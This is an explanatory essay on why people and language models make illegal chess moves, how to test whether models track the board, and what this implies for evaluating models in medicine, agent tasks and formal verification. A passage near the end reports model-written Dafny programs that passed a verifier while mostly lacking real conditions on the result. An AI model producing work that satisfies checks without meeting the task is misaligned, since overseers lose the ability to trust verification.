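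Magnus Carlsen once played three blindfold games at the same time with nine minutes for all his moves, usually answering within a second or two. He won all three without making an illegal move, according to *Carlsen's Blindfold Blitzkrieg* (2015). But three games are a small sample. If each lasted 40 moves, a player who made an illegal move 1% of the time would still have a 30% chance of making none in all 120.

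### Illegal moves with the board in view

Players who can see the board also make illegal moves, which is why the Laws of Chess have the penalties described earlier. In fast games with few arbiters, an illegal move stands if nobody objects before the opponent replies.

At the World Blitz Championship in December 2017, the grandmaster Ernesto Inarkiev was in check from Carlsen but gave a check of his own instead of answering it. Carlsen moved his king away. Inarkiev then stopped the clock and claimed that Carlsen's move was illegal. An arbiter awarded him the game, but the chief arbiter overruled the decision. Inarkiev certainly knew that a player must answer a check, so ignorance of the rule can't explain his move.

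Top players sometimes miss less familiar rules. A game ends at once when no sequence of legal moves could lead to checkmate, so any further move is illegal. In 2007 Viswanathan Anand captured a pawn against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, which left each side with only a king and a bishop, both bishops on squares of the same colour. Neither player could give checkmate, but Mamedyarov moved his king. The web page *illegal moves* says that apparently only the mathematician Noam Elkies noticed. Its author then searched more than four million games and found further cases from 1998 to 2011 involving players rated above 2700. These players knew where the pieces were, but either didn't know the rule or didn't notice that it applied.

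None of these cases gives a rate, because they don't include a count of all the legal moves played under the same conditions. Ordinary game records can't supply a rate either, since players correct illegal moves before the game continues and chess websites usually block them. Beginners and children presumably make more illegal moves than experienced players, but their rate is missing for the same reasons. The claim that competent people never move illegally is therefore not based on a measured rate. The closest figure is the 1.3% error rate of experts spotting checks on Reingold and colleagues' tiny boards, with an average response time of under a second. A player in a slow game has far more time but must check a much larger board.

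### Slip, memory failure or ignorance

The same illegal move can have different causes. One example is ...Nd4 by the pinned knight after Black's pawn has moved from d7 to d6.

In a slip, the player knows the position and the rule that a move may not expose one's own king, but doesn't check the diagonal. In a memory failure, the player has the wrong position in mind, with the pawn still on d7. In a case of ignorance, the player sees the position correctly but doesn't know the rule. Three simple tests can help tell these errors apart.

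| Cause | Told that the move is illegal | Asked to explain the move | Asked to set up the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Quickly sees the check | "I missed the bishop" | Pawn on d6 |
| Memory failure | Can't see what is wrong | "The pawn on d7 protects my king" | Pawn on d7 |
| Ignorance of the rule | Disputes it | "Knights can always jump there" | Pawn on d6 |

The blindfold experiments relied on the last test, and Knott relied on Gareyev's own explanation. It's best to ask players for the board first, because once they know that a move is illegal, they may work out what must be wrong and correct their mental board. Explanations given after the event are also less reliable, because people may invent a sensible reason for something they did without thinking.

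A player can make a memory error even with the board in view, for example by forgetting that the king has already moved and trying to castle.

### Putting these tests to a model

All three tests work on a model that can answer questions, though each needs some care.

If a harness rejects a model's first move and the second is legal, that is weak evidence that the first was a slip, because the model may just have switched to another common move. Asking the model which rule the first move broke is more informative. The tester should also challenge some legal moves, in case the model agrees whenever it is told a move was illegal.

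A model's explanation of a move may not describe the process that produced it, but errors in the explanation can still be useful. Kimi k2's comments at the Kaggle exhibition contained two kinds of mistake. Some placed pieces on the wrong squares, which suggests a memory failure. Others described pieces moving incorrectly, which looks more like a problem with knowing the rules.

Asking the model for the board has a similar weakness. The model may rebuild the position from the move list when asked, and produce a more accurate board than the one it used to choose its move. It may also produce a less accurate one because it struggles with FEN, so a plain list of pieces and squares is a fairer request. Showing the model the correct position and asking for a move again means it doesn't have to write out the board. If the illegal move disappears, the model had probably lost the position. If it makes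 the same kind of error with other pins on simple boards, it probably can't apply the rule.

Models are much easier to test than people because a tester can go back to the moment before the error and run each test on a fresh copy of the conversation, so one question can't influence the answer to another. The tester can also ask for the same move a hundred times. An illegal move that turns up three times looks like a slip, but one that turns up ninety-five times suggests that the model has the position wrong or is missing a rule.

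## Pattern matching or an internal model

A player can make an illegal move by slipping up, losing track of the position or not knowing a rule. Some critics go much further with language models, concluding from their illegal moves that the models have no internal model of the board at all.

### The argument from illegal moves

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of the things in some part of the world. One example is the board that a conventional chess program stores and updates after every move. Marcus argues that language models have nothing like it. In his view, they can get through the first moves of the Ruy Lopez by statistics alone, because those moves appear in so many games. By the middle of the game there are too many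 possible positions for this to work, and the models start making illegal moves.

He gives two main examples. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried to do that in a game. OpenAI's o3, playing White, tried to capture on d7 with a pinned pawn.

The argument can be put in four steps:

1. A player who had the position and the rules would not play an illegal move.
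2. Language models play illegal moves.
3. So they lack the position or the rules.
4. So they have no world model of chess.

Step 1 is false because people who know the position and the rules still make slips. Ernesto Inarkiev certainly knew that a player must answer a check. Marcus says that no experienced player would try to jump a queen over a knight, which is plausible for someone looking at a board. But Timur Gareyev announced several illegal moves when he couldn't see the board, and Marcus doesn't say whether ChatGPT had the board in view. Marcus also accepts that world models can be inaccurate or incomplete, and a player with a slightly wrong picture of the board will sometimes move illegally. Step 1 can be defended only as the claim that a player who knows the position and the rules would *rarely* move illegally, so the argument has to be about rates.

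Step 2 is true, but Marcus's examples don't show how often models make illegal moves. He quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who deliberately tried to make o3 play illegal moves and succeeded after four moves in one case and six in another. On the Glicko-2 leaderboard, where the harness shows the model the board, 99.2% of o3's first attempts at a move are legal.

The writer Scott Alexander objected that models keep improving while Marcus keeps listing their failures. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus called this true but incomplete. When models are shown the chess board, newer ones have mostly made legal moves at higher rates than older ones. But a harness that displays the board supplies much of what Marcus says the models lack, so these rates don't refute him.

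The inference from step 3 to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. A blindfold player who loses track of the position on move 30 still knew it on move 29. A player may also know both the position and the rules but fail to apply one to the other. The queen example can be read this way, since ChatGPT could state the rule it broke.

Marcus also argues, without relying on illegal moves, that nobody can point to an explicit data structure inside a language model that holds the board. The only solid evidence he knew of for a full internal model came from Othello. That claim was too strong, because Karvonen had already found and edited a representation of the board inside a chess network in 2024. But Marcus asks for a system that reliably maintains and uses a full model, and about 8% of that network's moves were illegal even on the edited board.

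### Four hypotheses

"Pattern matching" and "internal model" are too vague to test. These four hypotheses make more specific predictions:

- **Sequence matching.** The system continues a game with moves that often follow similar moves in the records. It has no information about what stands where.
- **Local rules.** The system applies many small rules, each tied to a few squares and each usually right. Nothing guarantees that the results add up to a correct board.
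- **Degrading board.** The system tracks the whole board by general rules but makes occasional mistakes, which it carries forward.
- **Unused board.** The system has the right board, but habit or some other process sometimes determines the move instead.

The table shows roughly what each one predicts.

| Test | Sequence matching | Local rules | Degrading board | Unused board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
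| Long games | Illegal moves jump once the game leaves familiar sequences | Errors appear when rare patterns do | Errors rise steadily with length | Length matters little |
| Random games | Most moves are illegal | More errors than in human games of the same length | About as many errors as in human games of the same length | The board stays right, but habit may cause illegal moves |
| Displayed board | Little help | Helps to locate pieces, but gaps in the rules remain | Removes most illegal moves | Little help |
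| Probes | No better than on an untrained network | Most squares right, with errors in the same patterns each time | Accurate early, worse later | Accurate even when the move is illegal |
| Interventions | Moves don't follow the edited board | Moves follow it in some patterns | Moves follow it | Moves follow it some of the time |
| Retries | Another common move, legal only by luck | Another failure in the same kind of position | Often illegal again, but legal on the mistaken board | Usually legal |

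The sequence-matching hypothesis fails most of these tests for networks trained on game records. Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT made legal moves after an opening that was missing from its training data, and its predictions changed to match edits to its internal board. The hypothesis fits some 2025 chat models better, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which seemed to guess in *ChessArena*'s blindfold mode. But about three in four of their blindfold moves were legal, which is probably more than familiar sequences alone would produce so deep into a game.

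The idea of local rules comes from a study of Othello, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024). In chess, the strongest evidence for such rules comes from comparing human games with random games of the same length. A model that updates its board by general rules should be about equally accurate in both, but the error rate of Walker and Lyons's largest transformer was about 65 times as high in the random games.

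*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small language model trained on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid. The model received the starting arrangement and wrote out the moves, so it had to keep track of the tiles. It solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. There are over ten trillion arrangements, so it can't have memorised the answers.

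Bhatia then gave it a puzzle one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Every training solution passes through such an arrangement just before it finishes, so the model had seen it many times. But it had almost certainly never seen it at the start, because random puzzles almost never begin so close to the end. If the model had relied only on where the tiles were, it should have handled the arrangement equally well in both places. Rules that depend on typical circumstances explain this combination of success and failure, while sequence matching and a general set of rules do not.

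The results for reasoning models in *ChessArena* best fit an internal board that becomes less accurate as the game goes on, since longer conversations made the models less reliable and showing them the position removed most of their failures. Kimi k2's four failed attempts in a row at the Kaggle exhibition also suggest that it had the position wrong or didn't fully know the rules, because a player that knew the position and the rules should usually recover after a rejected move.

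The clearest way to test whether a network tracks the board but fails to use it is to decode its board when it plays an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity did this and found that most of the Lichess network's illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so errors in that board can't explain them. For a network trained on far less data, a larger share of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, as expected if the board degrades. If the last layer's board is the one that matters, more training data may change the cause of illegal moves as well as their number.

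One system can also combine several of these mechanisms. An article in Quanta Magazine (2025) compares the search for a world model to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, because researchers look for a complete model and find separate pieces. Those pieces can still be useful, and in Othello-GPT they seem to build a representation of the board that later layers use.

### Competence and performance

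A model that represents the board internally but doesn't use it to choose a move raises the older question of how people can know a rule and still break it. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has usually just misspoken and knows that the past tense of *swim* is *swam*.

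In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should judge machines as carefully as psychologists judge people. He gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Dropping a toy may only show poor control of the hands, so psychologists test babies in ways that don't require hand control. Babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

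In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) write about a language model's competence rather than what it "knows". They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they describe three kinds of interference that can hide it. Chess has examples that resemble each kind.

Writing a position in FEN may require a skill beyond tracking the board. Models often do better on grammar tests when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to two sentences instead of asking which sentence is better. Similarly, GPT-4o almost always gave a high probability to legal next moves in games whose positions it couldn't write correctly in FEN.

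A model may also be unable to do enough computation before it moves. Google's gemini-3-flash-preview plays legal moves more often at higher reasoning settings, with the same weights. Testing it only at the lowest setting would have underestimated its ability.

Finally, one process may interfere with another. Millière and Rathkopf cite a network that had learned a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), but memorised answers still interfered with some of its results. In the same way, a language model's habit of answering a bishop on b5 with ...Nd4 might override a correct internal representation of the chess board.

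Whether a test condition counts as interference depends on which skill is being tested. Having to remember the position is a distraction if the test is of whether a model can apply the rules, so the tester can fairly display the board. But remembering the position is the task itself when the test is of whether the model can track it. A model that plays legally only when it can see the board has shown that it can apply the rules, but not that it can track the position.

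Reading a position is another separate skill. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that miscount the letters in "strawberry", which may reach them as the three tokens *str*, *aw* and *berry*. Since the model doesn't receive the letters individually, the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. A model that misplaces a knight because it miscounts the empty squares in a FEN code has a similar problem.

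If a model's defenders can call every illegal move a performance error, no result can count against its competence. The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if they name the condition that caused the error, remove it and test the model again.

Such tests can confirm that an ability is really missing. Firestone describes the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, whose vocal tract may have been unsuited to English. Researchers removed that obstacle by teaching Nim sign language from infancy, but he never learned its grammar. Image-recognition networks similarly failed at judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither the images nor the response format explained the failure, because the pictures were simple and the only answers were "same" and "different". On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million examples.

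The same method distinguishes two models in *ChessArena*. Showing o3 the board removed most of its failures, and it could list nearly all of a piece's legal moves, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of its blindfold failures. Qwen3-235B-A22B failed more often when shown the board and found only about half of a piece's legal moves. Forgetting the position can't explain those failures. A different prompt or more reasoning might still have helped, but that would need evidence.

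An aid given to a model must not supply the ability being tested. If a model gets a list of legal moves, good results are not evidence that it knew the rules, because a program choosing at random from that list would also play legally.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests judging a model's competence by the probabilities it gives to pieces of text, and its performance by its answers to prompts. Looking at probabilities can also make a model look worse. Othello-GPT's most probable move is almost always legal, but late in the game it also gives some probability to illegal moves.

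### What counts as an internal model

An internal model needs a representation of the board that researchers can decode and that the language model updates according to the rules and uses to choose moves. Anyone relying on it will also want it to be robust, meaning it works in unfamiliar games.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* gives exact forms for the first and third of these requirements, decodable and used. Let *x* be a move list. The network's earlier layers, *f*₁, turn it into internal activity *z*, and the later layers, *f*₂, turn *z* into probabilities for the next move. The conditions for chess are then:

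```
Decodable:  g(f1(x)) = the true board after x
Used:       h(f2(z)) = φ(g(z))
```

The function *g* is a simple probe that reads a board from *z*. The function *h* picks out one aspect of the output, such as which moves the network treats as possible, and *φ* computes the same aspect from the decoded board. Intervening on *z* tests the second equation, because the network's moves will match the edited board if the equation still holds. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, and the paper counts an approximate fit as evidence for a world model that partly explains the behaviour.

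Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. A board is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, so finding the board inside a network that received the position would show little. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can read it from the output. Walker and Lyons trained their networks to output the position, so the boards inside them are not emergent, however accurate they are.

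The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a related set of conditions. An internal state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman treats these conditions as sufficient together but does not claim that each is necessary.

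The table compares what different researchers ask for.

| | Decodable | Updated by the rules | Used | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* | Yes, by a simple probe | Left to later work | Yes, for a "causal" model | No, it may work in one domain only |
| Yetman | Yes, in a form the system can use | Not a separate condition | Yes | Yes, within a relevant range |
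| Vafa and colleagues | No | Yes, judged by behaviour | Judged only by behaviour | Yes |
| Marcus | Yes, as an explicit structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Much of the disagreement comes from these different standards. Othello-GPT meets the standard in the first row because its board state can be decoded and the model uses it. The version trained on championship games scored zero when Vafa and colleagues compared different move sequences that lead to the same position. Marcus wants something closer to a database, which hardly any neural network would contain even if it never played an illegal move.

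The standard for accuracy also varies. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Similarly, a chess player whose mental picture of the board has a pawn misplaced in a distant corner can make many legal moves, until a rook needs to pass that square.

General claims about language models vary in the same way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that findings about the inner workings of networks make it increasingly hard to maintain that they rely only on shallow statistics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, finds some evidence of world models in networks trained on games and mazes, but no strong evidence that language models develop abstract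 ones. She recommends asking which questions a world model should be able to answer, and how easily. For chess, these might include which piece is on c6, whether it can legally move, and whether it could if the pawn were still on d7.

Studies outside chess also find internal models that work under some conditions and fail under others. *From Word to World* (2025) tested whether language models could predict what happens next in text-based environments. It found strong evidence that they can act as world models, but their robustness depended on how much behaviour the training covered, how closely the test resembled the training and how complex the environment was. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) found that language models' use of world models was brittle when they reasoned about mechanical devices. Chess networks that track the board almost perfectly in human games but less well in random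 ones fit the same pattern.

Some philosophers doubt that an internal model would settle anything important. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses three case studies from philosophy to argue that human understanding involves more than tracking states and how they change. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and calls a world model "a representation without a practice", whose significance depends entirely on the people who interpret it. Even if they are right, experiments can still determine whether a network's internal board has a pawn on d7.

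### Which inferences hold

One illegal move proves that a system doesn't follow the rules perfectly or, in Balogh and Jelasity's terms, that it is not sound. The system may still have been tracking the board, since a slip, a single misplaced piece or a misread FEN code could each produce the same move.

A legal move proves even less about whether a model tracks the board. The model may have memorised the opening, chosen from a list of legal moves, or relied on an incorrect board on which the move was also legal. Yetman illustrates the general point with a driver called Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might have a map, but she might also have tried every road or kept turning right. If she fails to reach the school, she might still have a perfect map but have met a road closure.

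The rate of illegal moves is better evidence of whether a player tracks the board than any single move is. Suppose that in unfamiliar middle-game positions, a player who tracks the board moves illegally 0.5% of the time and one who doesn't 30% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) An illegal move is then 60 times as likely from the player who isn't tracking, but each legal move is 0.995/0.7, or about 1.42, times as likely from the player who is. If the moves are independent, twelve legal moves outweigh one illegal move, because 1.42 to the twelfth power is over 60.

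Whether legal moves are evidence of board tracking depends on the test conditions. In the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a player that matches patterns and a player with an internal model would both make legal moves almost every time, so even a hundred such games would provide almost no evidence of tracking. If the board is shown, neither player has to track it. Useful comparisons change only one condition, such as whether the player sees the board as well as the moves, or whether the moves come from human games or random games of the same length.

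The first of these comparisons is missing for the strongest general models of late 2026, because the harnesses that measure their legal-move rates show them the board on every turn.

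## Judging competence where errors are costly

People often judge expertise by how well someone talks about a subject. A person who can explain why Black should challenge the bishop on b5 almost certainly knows how a bishop moves, because people learn the rules before the strategy and use the same mental picture of the board for both. Strong human players seem to attempt illegal moves so rarely that if someone plays well, it is fair to expect their moves to be legal.

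In language models, playing strength and the ability to avoid illegal moves vary separately. On the Glicko-2 leaderboard, for example, gemini-3-flash-preview is much stronger than gpt-5.4 but attempts more illegal moves, so testers have to measure both. The same problem arises when a model reviews a patient's medicines or handles a customer's account, where mistakes do more harm than losing a game.

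### Why fluent answers mislead

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term *human generalization function* for how people guess what a model can do. They ask it a few questions and predict from the answers how it will do on others. Someone who sees a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary maths, but will conclude nothing about Japanese literature. The paper argues that a model that does better than another on every question can still be less useful if people trust it with questions it can't answer.

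This can happen in a hypothetical clinic with 80 routine cases and 20 hard ones. Model A gets 95% of the routine cases and 50% of the hard ones right, and model B gets 90% and 40%. A's routine answers impress the doctors so much that they give it every case, and it gets 76 + 10 = 86 right. With B, the doctors see enough mistakes that they keep the hard cases for themselves. If they get 19 of those right, the clinic gets 72 + 19 = 91 right in total.

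*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, collects cases where people's expectations of a model were wrong. One model could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Another correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote poems that broke it, much as ChatGPT explained that a queen can't jump over a knight and then tried to make that move. Newer models may well get these examples right, but people still risk misjudging a model as long as they expect one that has some ability to have the others that usually go with it in a person.

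### Whole tasks and repeated runs

A model whose moves are legal 98% of the time may still attempt an illegal move in more than half of its games. In other work, too, users need to know how often a system completes a whole task correctly and whether it would do so again.

Suppose two agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed in 90% of attempts. Agent A always solves the same nine tasks and never solves the tenth. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task on each run.

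| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved on all of five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The top two measures follow *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which measures capability by average success and reliability by success on every run. The last comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds in half its runs on every task. Users of agent A can learn to do the tenth task themselves, but no such precaution works with agent B.

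Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and even the newest models often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. Most models handled deliberate faults such as failed connections well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

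The overall score depends on how Rabanser and colleagues chose to weight its parts. They left safety out of the score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all the measures separate and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing, so that no one can choose a pass mark to suit the scores.

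The minimum standard for a model should depend on how much a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

Medical records provide a more realistic test. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, reviewed the records of 277 patients in England. A clinician found that 206 of them had a problem with their medicines, and the model had flagged all 206. But it got the whole review right, including what to do about any problem, for only 130 patients (46.9%).

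Even the perfect detection score is probably too high. The clinician could see the model's answer while judging each case, which makes agreement more likely. In repeat runs, the model flagged a patient again only 96.4% of the time, so a second run would probably have missed about seven of the 206. When the researchers scored ten runs per patient, the scores were highly consistent for only 14.2% of patients. The study's figures don't apply to the stronger models released since, but a single run with a yes-or-no score would hide the same weaknesses in any model.

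### Cases that rarely come up

Testing chess networks on random legal games revealed errors that tests on ordinary games had missed. Outside chess, a test of typical cases can also miss most of a model's weaknesses.

In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model had to decide whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new line of treatment. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of the changes but only 5.4% of the errors. Changes that involved a transplant made up 8.7% of the total and 34% of the errors, so the model was about 45 times as likely to make an error on one of these as on a switch to a different class of drug. A random sample of 100 changes would include only eight or nine that involved a transplant, too few for a useful estimate of the error rate on them.

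Unfamiliar cases can also be easy. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model failed the puzzle one move from its solution and also one that was already solved, where it only had to stop. Only about one random arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a test with 3,000 random puzzles, the number Bhatia used, would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such an arrangement.

In a medicines review, the equivalent of a solved puzzle is a patient who needs no changes. Normand and colleagues found that their model was least consistent on patients it had not flagged at first, and it flagged 37% of them on a repeat run. A good test should therefore include many patients who need no changes, as well as complicated ones.

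### Keeping track of the current state

A model may give sensible general advice and still be wrong about which medicines a patient takes now, which files a folder contains or how much money is in an account. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether models can keep track of current values. The model reads a stream of updates to as many as 46 items, in mixed order, and must give the latest value of each. They illustrate the task with a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, so the right answer is 125. Telling the models to ignore the older values helped very little.

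Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave a similar test to 39 models. Average accuracy fell from 94% when each item had three successive values to 3% when it had 300. In 56.1% of the errors, the model gave an earlier value of the right item. Models almost never invented a value. Blindfold chess players make a similar mistake when they place a piece on a square where it stood earlier in the game.

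The models differed widely. OpenAI's o1 was the best at recalling each item's first value but came 35th at recalling the latest, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well at both. The hardest setting had 13,800 entries, far more changes than a typical medicine list goes through, so the 3% figure does not estimate how well models would do with patients. But it does show that being good at finding old facts in a long record is poor evidence that a model can tell which facts are still true.

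Few medical studies test this directly. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of research on compiling and checking medicine lists, covers 94 studies. Almost all tested whether software could extract medicines from documents, and only two checked the accuracy of an existing list.

### A medicine list after 24 changes

This invented patient's medicine list has changed 24 times in a year. Four of the changes were to blood pressure medicines and 20 were to other medicines.

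```
 1   12 Jan   Start ramipril 2.5 mg daily
 6    9 Mar   Increase ramipril to 5 mg daily
11   20 May   Stop ramipril: swelling of the face
12   20 May   Start amlodipine 5 mg daily
```

The patient stopped taking ramipril in May after a dangerous reaction to it. In December the patient's blood pressure is still too high. A model reads the record and recommends increasing ramipril from 5 mg to 10 mg a day, with a blood test two weeks later to check the kidneys. The recommendation sounds knowledgeable and would be good advice for many patients, but like the knight's jump to d4, it is a familiar response that an earlier change has ruled out.

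A tester can look for the cause the same way as with an illegal chess move. On a fresh copy of the conversation, the tester asks only for the current medicines. If the answer includes ramipril, the model has lost track of the list. On another copy, the tester supplies the correct list and asks for advice again. The model might now suggest more amlodipine, which would be reasonable.

It might also suggest *adding* ramipril, because doctors often combine the two drugs and the list of current medicines doesn't mention the reaction. A picture of a chess board also leaves out necessary information, such as castling rights. The patient's current state has to include past reactions as well as current medicines.

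Now suppose a hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients with 24 changes each. If the model applies each change correctly 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, about 790 of its final lists will be right and 210 wrong. Suppose a third of the wrong lists, 70 in all, lead to advice that conflicts with the patient's record. If doctors who read only the advice find 90% of it reasonable, whether or not the list behind it is right, they will approve 900 recommendations, 63 of which conflict with the record.

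If the model made twice as many tracking errors, the doctors' approval rate would still be 90%. The hospital would discover the problem only by comparing the model's list with the real one.

### Help from the surrounding software

Medical software can help a model much as a chess harness does by showing the board or listing the legal moves. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) gave five open models records of 200 simulated patients in four formats and asked them to list each patient's active medicines. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which is 1 if a model lists every active medicine and no others.

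Mistral-7B scored 0.72 with the raw data and 0.91 with plain sentences that put the active medicines first. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.996 with the raw data but 0.874 with a timeline. These models are old, and newer ones may depend less on the format.

All four formats marked each medicine as active or not, so the software had already done the tracking and the models only had to read the result. When the raw data had more than 100 entries, the software also removed older entries but kept all the active medicines. A report that gave only the model's name and score would leave out this help.

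Software can also limit a model's performance. Normand and colleagues' model had no drug reference, and the records it received contained no doctors' notes. Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup per benchmark and warn that another might produce quite different reliability. A useful report therefore states what the model saw, which tools it had, how many attempts it got and whether the software or the model tracked the current state.

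### What a rule checker can catch

In chess, a harness can catch every illegal move with a few lines of code. This example uses the free Python library python-chess, which contains the rules:

```
board = chess.Board()
for move in moves:
    if move not in board.legal_moves:
        raise ValueError("illegal move")
    board.push(move)
```

The checker keeps its own correct board, so it doesn't depend on the model's.

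Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that none of 239 test programs can crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing could try only some of those inputs. A separate program checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. The guarantee assumes a simplified model of the processor and operating system, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of bug in the libraries.

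A proof is useful only if someone has stated the right property. Wayne (2026) makes this point about TLA+ in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. TLA+ is a language for describing how systems should behave, and it can't express some properties. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a verified program that is wrong. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the formal specification only requires the answer to be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification, so the verifier accepts it.

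To measure how much a verifier's approval meant in practice, they also used another team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition on the result that referred to the written specification, and 94.7% had no condition on the result. The programs may still have been correct, because the method relied on examples with known answers, which Dafny does not prove, but the verifier's approval was very weak evidence of that. In the researchers' own, stricter system, every verified program had a condition on the result that referred to the specification, and 11% to 15% still failed hidden tests.

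Most medical, legal and operational work has no complete set of rules to check against. Software can reject a dose that is too high, but it would accept 10 mg of ramipril for the invented patient because that is a normal dose. A check for past reactions would stop it only if someone had recorded the swelling in a field the software checks. Similarly, a program can confirm that a court case exists without establishing that the case supports a lawyer's argument.

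Strict rules can also reject good decisions. One patient in Normand and colleagues' study had prescriptions for two strengths of ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model flagged this as a mistake, but the patient needed both to make up a 3.75 mg dose, which no single tablet contains. A simple rule against duplicate prescriptions would also have wrongly flagged them.

Even a perfect rule checker would allow legal blunders, such as leaving a queen open to capture. In customer service, a refund of the wrong amount can still be a valid transaction. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations that Rabanser and colleagues found in τ-bench. In the NHS study, the model recommended restarting four kinds of heart medicine for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier. Each drug was a standard treatment for her conditions, so a checker based on the guidelines might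 have approved all four. The clinician judged the recommendations inappropriate for someone at her stage of life.

### The limits of generalising from chess

Chess is much simpler than a hospital because, as Walker and Lyons point out, it has no hidden information or noise. A medical record, by contrast, may list tablets that the patient never took or omit ones bought at a pharmacy. Normand and colleagues couldn't use the records to find out which patients had a problem. Doctors changed the medicines of 30.8% of patients after reviews that recorded a problem, and of 30.2% after reviews that recorded none. A model could therefore track every entry in the record correctly and still be wrong about the patient.

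Poor chess play is also weak evidence that a model will do badly elsewhere. AI companies may put little effort into training their models to play chess, and abilities that depend on different training can develop at very different rates. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, claude-fable-5.2 still attempted an illegal chess move about once in 55 tries.

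The checker explains part of this contrast. Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language whose software rejects any step that doesn't follow, so an error only took time to fix. A model that makes occasional errors can achieve a great deal under those conditions, but the same errors are much more dangerous in a medicines review, where no program can reject every bad recommendation.

Playing chess well is also weak evidence that a model is competent at other tasks. The 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct attempts fewer illegal moves than claude-fable-5.2, but this doesn't show that the older model would be better at reviewing a patient's medicines.
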